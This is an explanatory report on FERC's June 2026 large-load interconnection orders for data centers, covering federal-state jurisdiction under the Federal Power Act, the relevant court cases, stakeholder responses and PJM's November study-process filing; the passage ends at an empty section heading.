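FERC regulates what a transmission owner charges a utility for a new line, and state regulators decide which of the utility's retail customers pay that charge. The largest data centers complicate this division because they buy electricity at retail but connect directly to the interstate transmission system, as power plants do. In the June orders, FERC claimed authority over the transmission service that utilities buy for data centers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed that FERC also regulate a data center's own connection to the grid, but FERC did not decide whether it has that authority.

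### What the Federal Power Act gives to each side

In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that a company there sold to a utility in Massachusetts. No federal agency had the authority to set it either. Congress created that authority in 1935 with the Federal Power Act.

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over the interstate transmission of electricity and over wholesale sales in interstate commerce. States regulate retail sales, power plants and local distribution lines. They also decide where most transmission lines can be built, although Congress has since given FERC limited power to approve some lines that states block or delay. Other sections of the Act let FERC regulate practices that affect the rates it oversees.

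Section 201 does not mention how a retail customer connects to a transmission line. Utilities have handled these connections under state supervision, and FERC had never asserted authority over them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

### Wright's case for regulating the connection itself

Wright asked FERC to claim authority over all connections between large users and the transmission facilities it regulates, according to National Law Review. He started from FERC's exclusive authority over interstate transmission, which is settled law. He argued that because nobody can use a transmission system without connecting to it, the terms of connection are part of the terms of transmission service. FERC already applies this reasoning to power plants, and used it in 2003 to standardize how they connect.

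Wright then applied the same logic to large users. A 500 MW data center needs access to the same high-voltage lines as a 500 MW power plant, and a slow or discriminatory process could shut out either one. He also argued that connections of this size directly affect the rates FERC regulates, because they add demand to the wholesale market and can require upgrades that transmission customers pay for. In his view, the states would lose nothing because they would still regulate the retail sale.

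State regulators' best argument is against the comparison between data centers and power plants. A plant usually connects to sell power at wholesale, a sale FERC regulates, while a data center buys power at retail for its own use. FERC has regulated how some power users connect, and in the PJM order it cited its 2004 and 2006 rulings on Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. But those rulings concerned wholesale load, such as a town utility that buys power and resells it.

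The argument that FERC can regulate these connections because they affect wholesale rates also has no obvious limit. A steel mill affects wholesale prices, and so do a million air conditioners. If that effect were enough to put their connections under federal control, the states would have little left to regulate. Wright's 20 MW threshold would limit the number of customers affected, but the Act does not treat a 20 MW retail customer differently from a 2 MW one.

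A federal process could also conflict with a utility's duty under state law to serve customers in its territory. A state might order the utility to connect a data center by January while a federal rule made it wait until June. The Joint Consumer Advocates, from Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois, wanted to avoid such conflicts without excluding FERC, so they asked it for a "cooperative federalism model" for connections, curtailments and transmission costs that would preserve existing state authority.

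Wright's proposal covers only connections to transmission lines, so it avoids the objection that it regulates local distribution. A court could also accept that connecting a customer and selling it electricity are separate acts, and that the Act reserves only the sale to the states. No court had decided that question when Wright made his proposal.

### The narrower claim in the June orders

In the June orders, FERC based its authority on the transmission service that a utility buys, so it did not have to decide where federal authority ends and state authority begins. Before PJM or a transmission owner can provide that service for a new data center, someone has to study whether the grid can carry the power. The study determines which upgrades to build, and their cost goes into transmission rates. FERC concluded that because the study directly affects those rates, FERC has exclusive authority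 to ensure that the study process is lawful.

FERC used similar reasoning for its cost proposals. Upgrade costs are inputs to transmission rates, and FERC must prevent unfair shifts of those costs between transmission customers. For power plants that serve data centers, it relied on its existing authority over how generators connect. It reasoned that having a customer nearby does not by itself exempt a plant from that authority.

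The table applies FERC's account to a 500 MW data center in PJM.

| Decision | Who makes it, according to FERC |
|---|---|
| Where to build the data center | State and local authorities |
| Which companies may sell it electricity | The state |
| The price and terms of that retail sale | The state |
| How planners study the transmission service it needs | FERC |
| What the transmission owner charges the utility for upgrades | FERC |
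| How the utility divides that charge among its retail customers | The state |
| What mix of power plants the state should have | The state |
| How a new plant serving the data center connects to the transmission system | FERC |
| Other terms for connecting the data center itself | FERC did not fully address this |

In practice, FERC's narrower claim of authority covers much of what Wright wanted. Few large data centers in PJM would avoid the study process, because it would also cover those that a utility reports only as growth in its demand. But FERC would regulate that process through the tariff and the utility's service, and it did not propose a federal connection agreement for data centers.

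FERC wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its authority over other aspects of connecting large users "at this time". It could therefore return to Wright's broader theory later. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, an alert from the law firm Van Ness Feldman, calls the orders one of FERC's most explicit statements on where federal authority over large users ends. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

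FERC found only preliminarily that PJM's tariff is unlawful, but it asserted its authority to regulate the study process without that qualification. PJM can still argue that its tariff is good enough, but it would have a harder time persuading FERC that the states have jurisdiction over these studies.

### What the courts have decided

FERC supports its position with three court decisions, none of which involved a data center. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court reviewed a 1996 FERC rule that opened utilities' transmission lines to competitors. FERC had applied the rule to retail customers only where utilities sold transmission separately from electricity, not where they sold the two together as bundled service. New York and other states argued that FERC could not regulate retail transmission at all. Enron, then a large energy trader, argued that FERC should have covered bundled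 service too.

The Court rejected both challenges. It held that FERC's authority over interstate transmission is not limited to wholesale customers. It also held that FERC could choose not to regulate bundled service, assuming without deciding that FERC had the power to regulate it.

This decision strongly supports FERC's authority where a data center buys its own transmission. But most data centers in PJM buy bundled service, so FERC has to rely on the transmission service that their utilities take. That approach is legally safer in regions with a grid operator, where utilities take service for their retail customers under the operator's tariff. In 2004 a federal appeals court allowed FERC to charge some of MISO's operating costs to bundled retail load as well. Outside those regions, a utility can use its own lines to serve its own retail customers without buying service in the same way.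 A national rule would have raised the harder question of whether FERC has authority over that use of the lines in the Southeast and much of the West.

*FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) concerned payments to customers who reduce their electricity use. FERC had required grid operators, under certain conditions, to pay the same price for these reductions as for generation. Power plant owners objected that FERC was regulating retail customers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the payments directly affected wholesale rates and FERC had not set any retail price. The Court accepted that federal rules can affect the retail market, but said that FERC may not regulate retail sales themselves, however much they affect wholesale rates.

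The June orders easily meet the requirement of a direct effect, because planners choose an upgrade in the study and the transmission owner recovers its cost through a formula on file with FERC. The limit on regulating retail sales could be a bigger problem, depending on what the operators put in their tariffs. The 2016 decision also noted that states could stop their retail customers from joining the payment program, and FERC has not suggested letting states opt out of the study process. That may not matter much, because in 2020 an appeals court upheld a FERC rule on battery storage that gave states no such choice.

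The third decision, *NARUC v. FERC* (2007), upheld FERC's standard procedures for connecting large generators. State regulators had objected that the procedures also covered some connections to local distribution lines. The appeals court in Washington answered that FERC was regulating the terms of the connections, which the court described as "relationships between parties with respect to electricity flowing over facilities", and not the lines themselves. FERC quoted that description in June.

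FERC cites this decision for its authority over power plants that serve data centers, and the decision fits those plants well. It gives less support to Wright's theory. A data center's connection is also a relationship between parties, but in the 2007 case FERC claimed authority over distribution lines only where they already carried service under a federal tariff and the generator planned to sell at wholesale, which a data center does not do.

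### Does the study decide when a data center gets power?

FERC says it does not intend to intrude on state authority over retail service. But a data center cannot safely draw its full demand until the transmission owner has built the upgrades the study identifies. A quick study could let the data center open sooner, and a decision that it needs a new line could delay it by years, whatever the state regulator wants.

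Under the 2016 decision, such an effect would not make the study process unlawful. The wording of the tariff matters more. A requirement that PJM finish a study within 90 days and list the necessary upgrades would be a rule about transmission. But if the tariff barred a utility from serving a retail customer until the customer had bought its site and posted a deposit, a state could argue that FERC was regulating retail service.

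Some of FERC's suggestions come close to the line between federal and state authority. The suggested limits on how fast demand can change would usually bind the utility, but only the data center can control how fast its computers' power use changes. A state might therefore see the limits as federal regulation of a retail customer, imposed through the utility. FERC can reply that a wholesale customer often has to make arrangements with its own customers to meet the terms of its service.

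FERC has been cautious about letting PJM decide which users get power. On 23 March 2026, it denied the market monitor's complaint and declined to rule that PJM could refuse transmission service to large users it could not serve reliably. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would violate statutory or regulatory requirements without that authority.

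FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan on 9 October, partly because it intruded on state authority, Howland reported. The plan included a mandatory registry of large customers whose power PJM could curtail during shortages, according to National Law Review.

The plan would have forced cuts on data centers without new capacity. A utility that takes non-firm transmission service for a data center, by contrast, chooses a service that allows cuts, and FERC treats the terms of that service as a federal matter. The October decision suggests that a grid operator has less authority to impose cuts on a particular class of retail customers without their consent.

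*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported in November that PJM plans to study large users and power plants together. The plan could again test the limits of FERC's authority. FERC clearly has authority over the power plants. For the large users, it would have to show that the review concerns transmission service and does not control access to retail service. PJM cannot resolve that question by volunteering the change, because a company's consent does not give FERC powers that Congress left to the states.

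### Do payment agreements reach into retail rates?

The proposed cost recovery agreements raise a similar issue. An agreement is fairly safe from legal challenge when the utility guarantees the payment, because FERC regulates what utilities pay for transmission. The state would still decide how the utility collects the money from the data center and its other customers.

The division between federal and state authority is less clear when the data center signs a contract directly with the transmission owner, as in the ComEd agreements. FERC did not find these contracts necessary. But it said that if they guarantee payments toward a transmission owner's federally regulated costs, the parties should file them with FERC, even if state law required them. FERC also said it did not intend to prevent states from protecting retail customers through their own tariffs for large users.

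Conflicts could still arise over who benefits from a data center's payments. Suppose a data center pays a guaranteed $10 million to a utility that accounts for 60 percent of the demand in its transmission zone. If a state tariff credits the payment to the utility's retail customers, they receive all $10 million. If the utility instead passes the money to the transmission owner to reduce the zone's costs, as FERC suggests, every transmission customer in the zone benefits, and the utility's retail customers receive $6 million.

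A state regulator could argue that FERC had taken $4 million from customers the regulator was trying to protect. FERC could answer that the other utilities also helped pay for the upgrade and deserve a share. FERC's promise not to interfere may not resolve such a dispute, because federal law overrides a state rule that contradicts a rate or contract FERC has approved.

State regulators also have limited power over transmission costs. Under the filed rate doctrine, a state must generally let a utility recover transmission charges that FERC has approved. The state can shift those costs between data centers and households, but only among the utility's own customers. Maryland's regulators therefore cannot charge Virginia customers for a line that PJM planned because of data centers in Virginia.

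### Can a data center buy transmission for itself?

A data center that wants non-firm service could get it without its utility's cooperation if it could buy transmission directly. PJM's tariff allows this only if state law or a voluntary offer permits it, and FERC left that condition in place. According to Steptoe, FERC bypassed the question of whether large users themselves are eligible customers.

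In 1992 Congress added section 212(h) to the Federal Power Act, which bars FERC from ordering transmission of electricity directly to a final user. Congress wanted states to keep control over whether retail customers could leave their local utility. Once a state or utility allows direct transmission, FERC can regulate its terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2002, but it cannot require either to allow it.

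Because the condition depends on state law and voluntary offers, a company could face different rules at two identical sites in PJM. Even in states that let customers choose their electricity supplier, the supplier or local utility, rather than the data center, may take the transmission service. The data center can then negotiate with that supplier or utility for a flexible service but may have no right to demand it.

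A state could give data centers that right without waiting for Congress or FERC. It might hesitate, because if a large user leaves the utility's ordinary service, other customers could have to pay costs the utility had expected that user to share. The state would have to decide which charges the data center still owes.

### Requests for changes and possible court cases

Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC for a rehearing within 30 days. The ratepayer advocates who objected to the PJM order filed on July 17, within that period. They asked FERC to expand and clarify the order, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*.

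The advocates wanted more federal action. FERC expects states to use better cost data to protect households, but the advocates argued that FERC had assumed the states have powers "that they do not clearly have". They gave the example of a 200 MW data center that needs $232 million of transmission investment. In the first year, transmission customers would have to pay $36 million for this investment. Under PJM's rules, customers other than the data center would pay $15 million of that, or 42 percent. Publishing these figures would not let a state move the cost to another transmission customer.

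This objection exposes a weakness in how FERC divided responsibilities. FERC did not propose changing how PJM divides regional costs, and the states have no power to do so. FERC and the states could both stay within their authority and still leave some households paying for data centers elsewhere. FERC has the power to change PJM's rules, so the gap results from the remedy it chose. The advocates also wanted payments under cost recovery agreements to go promptly to the customers who had paid the extra costs.

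The June orders only demand answers, so a court is unlikely to use them to rule on the boundary between federal and state authority until FERC issues something more final. The older PJM co-location case is further along. FERC's *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026), issued in February, shows that if FERC does not act on a rehearing request within 30 days, the parties may treat it as denied and go to court, even though FERC can keep considering it.

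FERC answered the co-location requests on 18 June. If a party takes that case to court, the court could rule earlier on how far FERC can go in setting transmission terms for data centers. But the data centers in that case share a connection with a power plant, so a ruling for FERC would not necessarily apply to data centers that connect in the ordinary way.

### States are writing their own rules

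States are acting before a court has defined their authority. Pennsylvania's utility commission issued a final order on interconnection and tariffs for large users on 12 May 2026, five weeks before FERC acted. Wright had asked FERC to write national rules on interconnection too. Later in May, in *Petition for Reconsideration or Clarification*, Jouenne (2026) asked the Pennsylvania commission to revisit or explain its order.

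Maryland's draft rules would apply to users of at least 100 MW, while Virginia and Ohio set their thresholds at 25 MW, according to *Proposed data center consumer protection regulations need tightening, OPC tells state regulators*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. The office argued that the state commission already had the authority to choose a lower threshold, but suggested that the commission might ask the legislature to change the law to avoid legal uncertainty.

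If PJM adopted FERC's suggested threshold, a 60 MW data center connecting above 69 kilovolts would go through the federal study process in Virginia, Ohio and Maryland. It would also have to meet state rules for large users in Virginia and Ohio, but not in Maryland under that state's draft threshold. FERC can require PJM to study Maryland and Virginia sites in the same way, but it cannot make Maryland protect its retail customers as Virginia does.

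## How governments, companies and consumer groups responded

Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked for a national rule and state regulators had fought the idea, yet both sides welcomed FERC's orders on 18 June. So did utilities, chip makers and several environmental groups. Agreement was easy because the orders had not changed anyone's rates or rights, and each group could still hope that the grid operators would settle the details in its favor.

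### Who changed position after 2025

The Energy Department changed its position the most. In October 2025 it wanted FERC to regulate how large users across the country connect to the grid. In June the Department of Energy (2026) applauded six narrower orders and did not object to the lack of a national rule. Deputy Secretary James Danly called the orders "an important step". The department had promised faster power for AI, and the deadline it had set had passed seven weeks earlier, so it had reason to prefer a quick result to a broader one.

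State regulators held to their position that FERC should respect state authority. Their association, NARUC, passed a resolution to that effect in November 2025, according to *Regulators press FERC on state authority as Trump promotes data centers* (Camacho, 2025). In April 2026 NARUC was still warning FERC that federal rules would make it harder for states to adapt and to keep power affordable. After the orders, NARUC (2026) thanked the commissioners for recognizing the states' role and the need for transparent transmission rates, which retail customers end up paying, but it withheld judgment on the substance until its members had read the orders.

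Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman who spent 17 years as a utility regulator in Virginia, told Law360 in 2025 that federal authority over a retail customer would be "a great intrusion on state authority". In June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, he praised FERC for issuing separate orders instead of adopting the department's "very flawed regulation".

Investor-owned utilities also got roughly what they had requested. The Edison Electric Institute, which had wanted to avoid a fight over jurisdiction, praised the orders for building on state and regional work. Utilities want to sell power to data centers and earn a return on new lines, but they need to know who will pay if a project fails. Zujian Li of the credit rating firm Morningstar DBRS told Howland that the main benefit for utilities is a clear framework for who pays and for how long. The orders did not give FERC control over the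 transmission part of retail rates, which was the outcome the Large Public Power Council had feared most.

Technology companies had disagreed about what FERC should do. OpenAI wanted a "national interest" designation that would give the largest projects a federal fast lane, Latitude Media reported, while the Data Center Coalition urged FERC to respect the states' role. The June orders are much closer to what the coalition wanted. Daly and Levy reported that technology companies and data center developers welcomed the prospect of faster connections. But one of their lawyers, Mona Dajani of the law firm Cooley, told Howland that there would be six regional answers on six timelines, so a deal signed under PJM's current tariff carries different risks from one signed in MISO or CAISO.

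### Whether FERC went far enough

The most common complaint was that FERC left out the regions without a grid operator, where about a third of Americans live. Former commissioner Allison Clements, now a partner at a firm that advises on digital infrastructure, told Howland that FERC had left people there without cost and transparency protections by "punting on the tougher jurisdictional questions". Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, said those regions typically have the worst transmission and connection practices. The Southern Environmental Law Center also objected to the Southeast's exclusion, Sorg and Paullin reported.

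Gretchen Kershaw of the consulting firm Grid Strategies wanted FERC to act there too and thinks it has more authority than it claimed. But Kershaw thinks FERC can act faster, and its decisions will last longer, if it keeps the risk of litigation low.

Hartman considers the orders "far more substantively ambitious" within the six regions than Wright's proposal. FERC claimed less authority than Wright wanted but went into more detail on matters such as transmission service for flexible users. Power for Tomorrow, which campaigns for traditional regulated utilities over competitive power markets, also praised the regional approach. The group has an interest in drawing attention to the markets' failures, and it singled out PJM's capacity shortfall in its statement.

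Analysts disagreed more about how soon anything would change. *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026), from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, expected "highly compressed" timelines for data centers. It estimated that a user above 200 MW now waits at least five years from its request to the start of operation, including time to build any upgrades.

Hartman expected the 60-day deadline to produce "relatively cursory reports" rather than detailed reforms, because regional stakeholders often need several years to agree on such changes. In *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 paper for the think tank CSIS, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist compared the six operators' existing policies with FERC's five areas of reform. They judged that only 6 of the 30 combinations of operator and area plausibly met FERC's standard, and that no operator was likely to pass in every area.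 They predicted a "multiyear, piecemeal modernization".

Even Majkut and colleagues' count of six may be too high. They thought that PJM and SPP might pass the test of protecting customers from upgrade costs, although FERC had raised concerns about both. The count shows how far the operators had to go in July and doesn't cover their later responses.

Members of Congress from both parties liked the regional approach. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, said "I love it", according to press reports cited in the law firm Sidley's summary, *FERC Launches Region-Specific Reform Initiative for Large-Load Interconnection and Co-Location* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican and former state regulator, said FERC had correctly treated each region as its own jurisdiction.

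FERC may find it harder to act independently of the administration in future. Wright's request had already raised questions about that independence. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that commissioners at independent agencies are no longer protected from being fired without cause. According to Legis1's *Senators Press FERC on Who Pays for Data Center Power*, former FERC commissioners of both parties have cautioned that the law governing FERC contains the same protections. If those protections no longer hold, a president could remove commissioners who turned down a request like Wright's.

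### Faster connections or lower bills

In their headlines on the day of the orders, the Associated Press said regulators had told grid operators to speed power to data centers, while E&E News said FERC was acting to "protect electricity ratepayers". FERC says it can do both, but the two aims can conflict, for example when a developer has to post large financial guarantees before a utility will start work.

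Nvidia, whose chip sales can fall when data centers have to wait for power, sees hardly any conflict between connecting them and keeping electricity affordable, because it expects new users to lower everyone's rates. Its *How FERC's Large-Load Interconnection Actions Help Address Grid Stress, Improve Affordability* cites a forecast by the California utility PG&E that each additional gigawatt of data centers could cut rates by 1 to 2 percent under the right conditions.

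In its post, NVIDIA writes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory linked a 10 percent increase in a state's electricity use to a drop in prices of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That drop is roughly a third of what US households typically pay, so the company probably misplaced a decimal point. NVIDIA also describes FERC's framework as already "in place", with large customers funding their own upgrades, but FERC had only suggested a minimum payment.

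Johannes Pfeifenberger of the consulting firm Brattle similarly predicted, in remarks that Sidley quotes, that the policies would ensure that new users "pay for the full incremental costs they add". That will happen only if the operators adopt payment terms based on full cost and FERC approves them.

Consumer groups had less confidence in FERC. Two months before the orders, Public Citizen argued in *FERC Must Reconsider Risks Posed by Data Centers to Power Grids* that the power system could not reliably accommodate loads as large as data centers. It objected to FERC's dismissal of the complaint by PJM's market monitor. State ratepayer advocates wanted FERC to go further than its June order and make data centers pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

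Industrial users have interests on both sides. A new factory that needs 60 MW could get the same faster study as a data center, but an existing factory pays transmission charges and could have to help pay for a data center's line. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance told Daly and Levy that the orders respond in particular to big power users, who face unclear connection rules, and to state regulators, who need to know who should pay for regional transmission.

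The Senate energy committee questioned all five commissioners on 22 July. Legis1 reported that Republicans praised FERC for avoiding a national mandate, and Democrats warned against making existing customers subsidize technology companies. Nobody defended shifting costs onto households, but the senators disagreed about how to prevent it. The orders leave that question to later decisions on each tariff.

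By autumn, the Energy Department was also putting more emphasis on who pays, and it backed FERC in the dispute over the cost of PJM's backstop auction.

### Gas, storage and renewables

Environmental groups disagreed about the orders. Sierra Club (2026) said many of the provisions "pave the way for critical clean energy build-out", but that the details would need "significant fine-tuning". It noted that more than 4,000 of its members had written to FERC about bills, health and the environment. Evergreen Action's *FERC Data Center Order Prioritizes Demand, Leaves Clean Energy Behind* (2026) took the opposite view on clean energy and demanded that data centers pay for the pollution they cause.

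Clean energy companies mostly welcomed the orders, because many sell what FERC wants grid operators to consider. Utilize Coalition's *Industry Leaders Commend FERC for Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) praised the orders. The coalition's backers include companies that help customers shift their demand. Advanced Energy United's *FERC Tells Grid Operators to Make it Easier to Connect Data Centers* cited "meaningful progress". After the December ruling on co-location in PJM, the trade group had argued that batteries, solar and wind are well suited to serving large users.

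The renewable energy council ACORE was more reserved. Its *Statement on FERC Actions Regarding Large Load Interconnection* called the orders a "constructive step" but asked for further work on connecting generators and expanding transmission. Wind and solar farms are often far from their customers, so many would gain more from new long-distance lines than from a faster study for plants next to data centers.

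Companies with existing gas and nuclear plants have a different advantage, because their plants are already connected to the grid and can run around the clock. Analysts at the research firm Capstone called the December ruling a "major victory" for such companies in PJM, including Constellation, Vistra and Public Service Enterprise Group, Utility Dive reported. The June orders could create similar opportunities in other regions.

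Developers were planning mostly gas-fired generation before any tariff changed. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that developers will build more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site generation. Another firm, Halcyon, has identified 28 GW of gas plants in development for that purpose, although many may never open.

FERC's suggestions do not favor any fuel, but other federal policies can favor some fuels over others. On the day of the orders, the Trump administration paid $765 million to cancel offshore wind leases, according to *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections* (Stan, 2026). At the July hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said delays to offshore wind projects were raising utility costs by about $11.6 billion a year, a figure from a report he had released.

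### Local opposition and the November ballot measures

By June 2026, many communities did not want data centers at all. Daly and Levy described growing opposition over energy use, noise, air pollution, water shortages and the loss of farmland. The Washington Examiner called data centers a political problem for Republicans before the midterm elections, because voters had begun to blame the centers for higher electricity bills.

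Consumer Energy Alliance said in *CEA Commends FERC for Taking Action on Large Load Interconnections* that the orders might "stymie some of the vocal and irrational opposition". Before the orders were issued, however, Christie had warned in E&E News' *‘The absolute edge of precedent’* that putting data centers ahead of every other concern would "only fuel extreme measures", including outright bans.

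On 3 November voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The votes took place only where opponents were organized enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the results don't measure national opinion. They also don't show that the June orders caused the opposition, much of which is about matters FERC does not regulate.

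FERC cannot overrule a local government that refuses a data center. If a county denies a building permit after a developer completes a 90-day study for a 500 MW site, the developer needs a new study for another site, and other customers may have to pay for any line the utility has already started to build. Wright's national rule would not have avoided this problem, because it also dealt with grid connections rather than permission to build.

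Faster studies could still make a refusal less of a setback for developers. A developer who gets results in three months can compare several sites before committing to one and give up a contested site sooner. Public data on upgrade costs could also help residents judge a company's promise that its data center will not raise their bills.

Some of the faster ways to get power to data centers could increase local opposition. A data center that brings its own gas plant, or runs diesel generators when the grid is short of power, may need fewer new transmission lines, but its neighbors get more noise and air pollution.

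## What PJM has done since

On 16 November 2026, two weeks after those votes, PJM asked FERC to approve a new process that would take about a year to study data centers and power plants together. PJM runs the country's largest grid and has the greatest concentration of data centers, so its response is the main test of whether the June orders will speed up connections. PJM's existing tariff stays in force until FERC rules on the plan.

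### The pause from August to November

On 28 July, PJM asked FERC to put the whole case on hold for 90 days while it prepared a section 205 filing, rather than try to defend its tariff by the August deadline. A group of transmission owners including AEP, Dominion, Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL made the same request that day. Silver Run Electric, a small transmission owner, followed on 3 August, the last day for such requests.

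PJM told FERC that its filing would speed up applications and studies, prevent cost shifting, create services for flexible large loads and improve the study of power plants near large users. It also promised to consider the complaints in recent rehearing requests, including the one from ratepayer advocates in four states. Constellation, a coalition of industrial customers and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association supported the pause.

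FERC (2026) granted all three requests on 14 August. It moved the deadline for responses to 16 November and the deadline for answers to those responses to 16 December.

The pause could last much longer than 90 days. FERC had warned against extensions, but under its August order, any party that makes a section 205 filing by 16 November no longer has to respond to the show cause order. The case then stays on hold until FERC decides otherwise. By filing its plan on the last day, PJM avoided having to argue that its current tariff is lawful.

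### How the new study would work

PJM presented its first outline to members on 30 July. *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach* (Donnie Bielak, 2026) proposed adding large users to the process PJM already uses for new power plants and long-term transmission requests. PJM would shorten that process to a single phase of about 12 months. To cope with the number of requests, it was considering stricter entry requirements, a limit on applications and more automation.

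Bielak, who directs PJM's interconnection planning, also described what a data center could draw before its upgrades are finished. PJM would use an existing test, called interim deliverability, to find out how much firm service the grid could already support. If the test showed the grid could reliably deliver 300 MW to a 500 MW data center, the first 300 MW might be firm from the start, and only the other 200 MW would face early cuts. That would be more attractive than the interim service FERC described in June, which is entirely non-firm.

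On 18 August Bielak (2026), in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*, divided the 12 months into stages:

1. Before a study cycle opens, software checks each developer's site rights and technical data, and developers correct any errors it finds.
2. For three months, PJM screens the projects in three to five rounds of two to three weeks each. In every round it runs simplified reliability tests and estimates the cost and construction time of the upgrades. Developers that want to stay must put up security for a growing share of that cost. Those that reach the end have covered 100 percent and receive a provisional agreement.
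3. For eight months, PJM and the transmission owners run the full set of tests, including the ones they cannot simplify, such as stability and short-circuit studies. The owners design the upgrades, and PJM tests them and works with the owners to get their size right.
4. In the last month, PJM issues a final agreement with updated costs and dates.

If PJM's early tests showed that a data center needed $100 million of upgrades, its developer would have $100 million at risk after three months. SPP's deposits for a 500 MW data center total $335,000, so PJM's security requirement would do far more to discourage a company from applying in five places at once. It would also be harder on serious developers. If the full study later put the cost at $130 million, the developer would have to accept the higher bill or withdraw and possibly lose the security.

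According to Bielak's August slides, PJM did not intend to change transmission owners' procedures for connecting large users, the definition of an eligible customer, or the way owners recover their costs. A data center would therefore still go through its utility's connection process as well as PJM's study.

### Late drafts and an advisory vote

PJM originally planned three meetings with members and other interested parties, on 30 July, 18 August and 16 September. According to PJM's *Co-Located Load Order Workshop* page, it later added sessions on 30 September, 5, 16 and 26 October, and 12 November. On 5 October, PJM explained how it might carry out cuts to flexible large loads.

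PJM scheduled a non-binding advisory vote of its Members Committee for 28 October. It had circulated drafts earlier that month, but on 23 October it posted five more sets of tariff changes, including the definitions and the terms of the new services, leaving members only five days to study them.

Participants had also asked for specific changes. In feedback that PJM (2026) published after the first session, Constellation urged PJM to write rules for new power plants that serve nearby users, and thought PJM could make significant progress on this without much extra effort.

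### What PJM filed, compared with what FERC suggested

PJM calls its plan Fast Energization. The filing runs to 1,067 pages, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Isabel Miller, 2026). The table compares FERC's June suggestions with PJM's announcement of the filing, PJM's August framework and the plans the transmission owners described to FERC.

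| Subject | FERC's suggestion in June | Proposal from PJM or the owners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a large load | New customer at one site, 50 MW or more, above 69 kV, not co-located | PJM drafted new definitions in October, but its announcement gives no threshold | Depends on the tariff wording |
| Applications | Accepted at any time | Study cycles that begin with a screening stage | Developers may have to wait for a cycle to open |
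| Study time | 60 to 90 days | About 12 months, including the final agreement | About four times FERC's upper limit |
| Readiness payments | A non-refundable fee and commitments that grow in stages | Stricter and earlier requirements; in the August framework, security for 100 percent of estimated upgrade costs | Probably stricter than FERC's outline |
| Flexible services | One interim and two permanent services | New services for users that can limit their demand | The owners set the rates |
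| Nearby generation | A study or service for plants that limit their output | A joint study of plants and large users | PJM's announcement mentions no shorter study for paired plants |
| Upgrade costs | A searchable public page | Access for states to the costs that data centers cause | Similar aim |
| Cost recovery agreement | A minimum payment backed by security | The owners planned a standard agreement | The amount of the minimum payment is critical |
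| Penalties | Enforceable operating terms | The owners planned financial penalties for users that exceed their limits | PJM and the owners each control part of the enforcement |
| Effective date | Enough time to protect existing deals | PJM wants a decision within 120 days | A decision date is not a start date |

The biggest gap is in the study time. PJM now proposes a year, though its earlier comments to FERC cited or supported a 90-day limit. It can argue that developers would get useful results much sooner, because the screening stage would give them a cost estimate within three months. FERC wanted a non-binding estimate within about the same time.

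But the early tests would not cover how data centers behave during disturbances, one of the concerns FERC wanted studied. PJM would not run its stability tests until the eight-month stage, so a developer could know the approximate cost of a new line after three months and still not know whether the site needs expensive equipment to keep the local grid stable.

The study cycles could add to the delay. If PJM opened one cycle a year, a developer that just missed one would wait almost two years for a final agreement.

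PJM says the plan would cut the process from two years to one. That comparison makes more sense for power plants, which already go through a PJM study process, than for data centers, which mostly go through their local utility. A data center whose utility now finishes its studies in eight months could wait longer under the plan.

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association called the plan a "flawed overhaul" on 1 December. In August, his group had supported PJM's request for more time.

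A joint study would show where a nearby plant reduces the need for new lines and let PJM design one upgrade for several projects. But a plant built for a single data center would have to go through the same year-long process as plants that sell to the whole region, unless PJM gave it a shorter one like SPP's 150-day process.

The joint study also makes each project's costs depend on the decisions of more companies. When a large data center withdraws, a power plant may lose the nearby demand that kept its upgrade costs down. PJM hopes that raising the security early will push weak projects out before the full study begins. Some projects will probably still leave later, for instance because a county refuses a permit or a customer cancels a lease.

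### The separate filing on staying connected

PJM's second filing, on 16 November, covered ride-through. In September, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) had linked this work to FERC's June order, in which FERC asked whether PJM needed rules on how large users behave during disturbances and how they return to the grid afterwards.

The July disconnection in northern Virginia made the issue more urgent. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) now puts the lost demand at nearly 3.9 GW and reports effects on voltage, frequency and power flows throughout the Eastern Interconnection. PJM says it managed these effects safely.

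The new ride-through rules would set thresholds within which data centers and other large computing sites must stay connected instead of switching to their own generators. The rules respond to only one of FERC's concerns about daily operation. Because PJM filed them separately from the new study process, FERC could approve them even if it rejected that process.

### Why PJM controls only half of the answer

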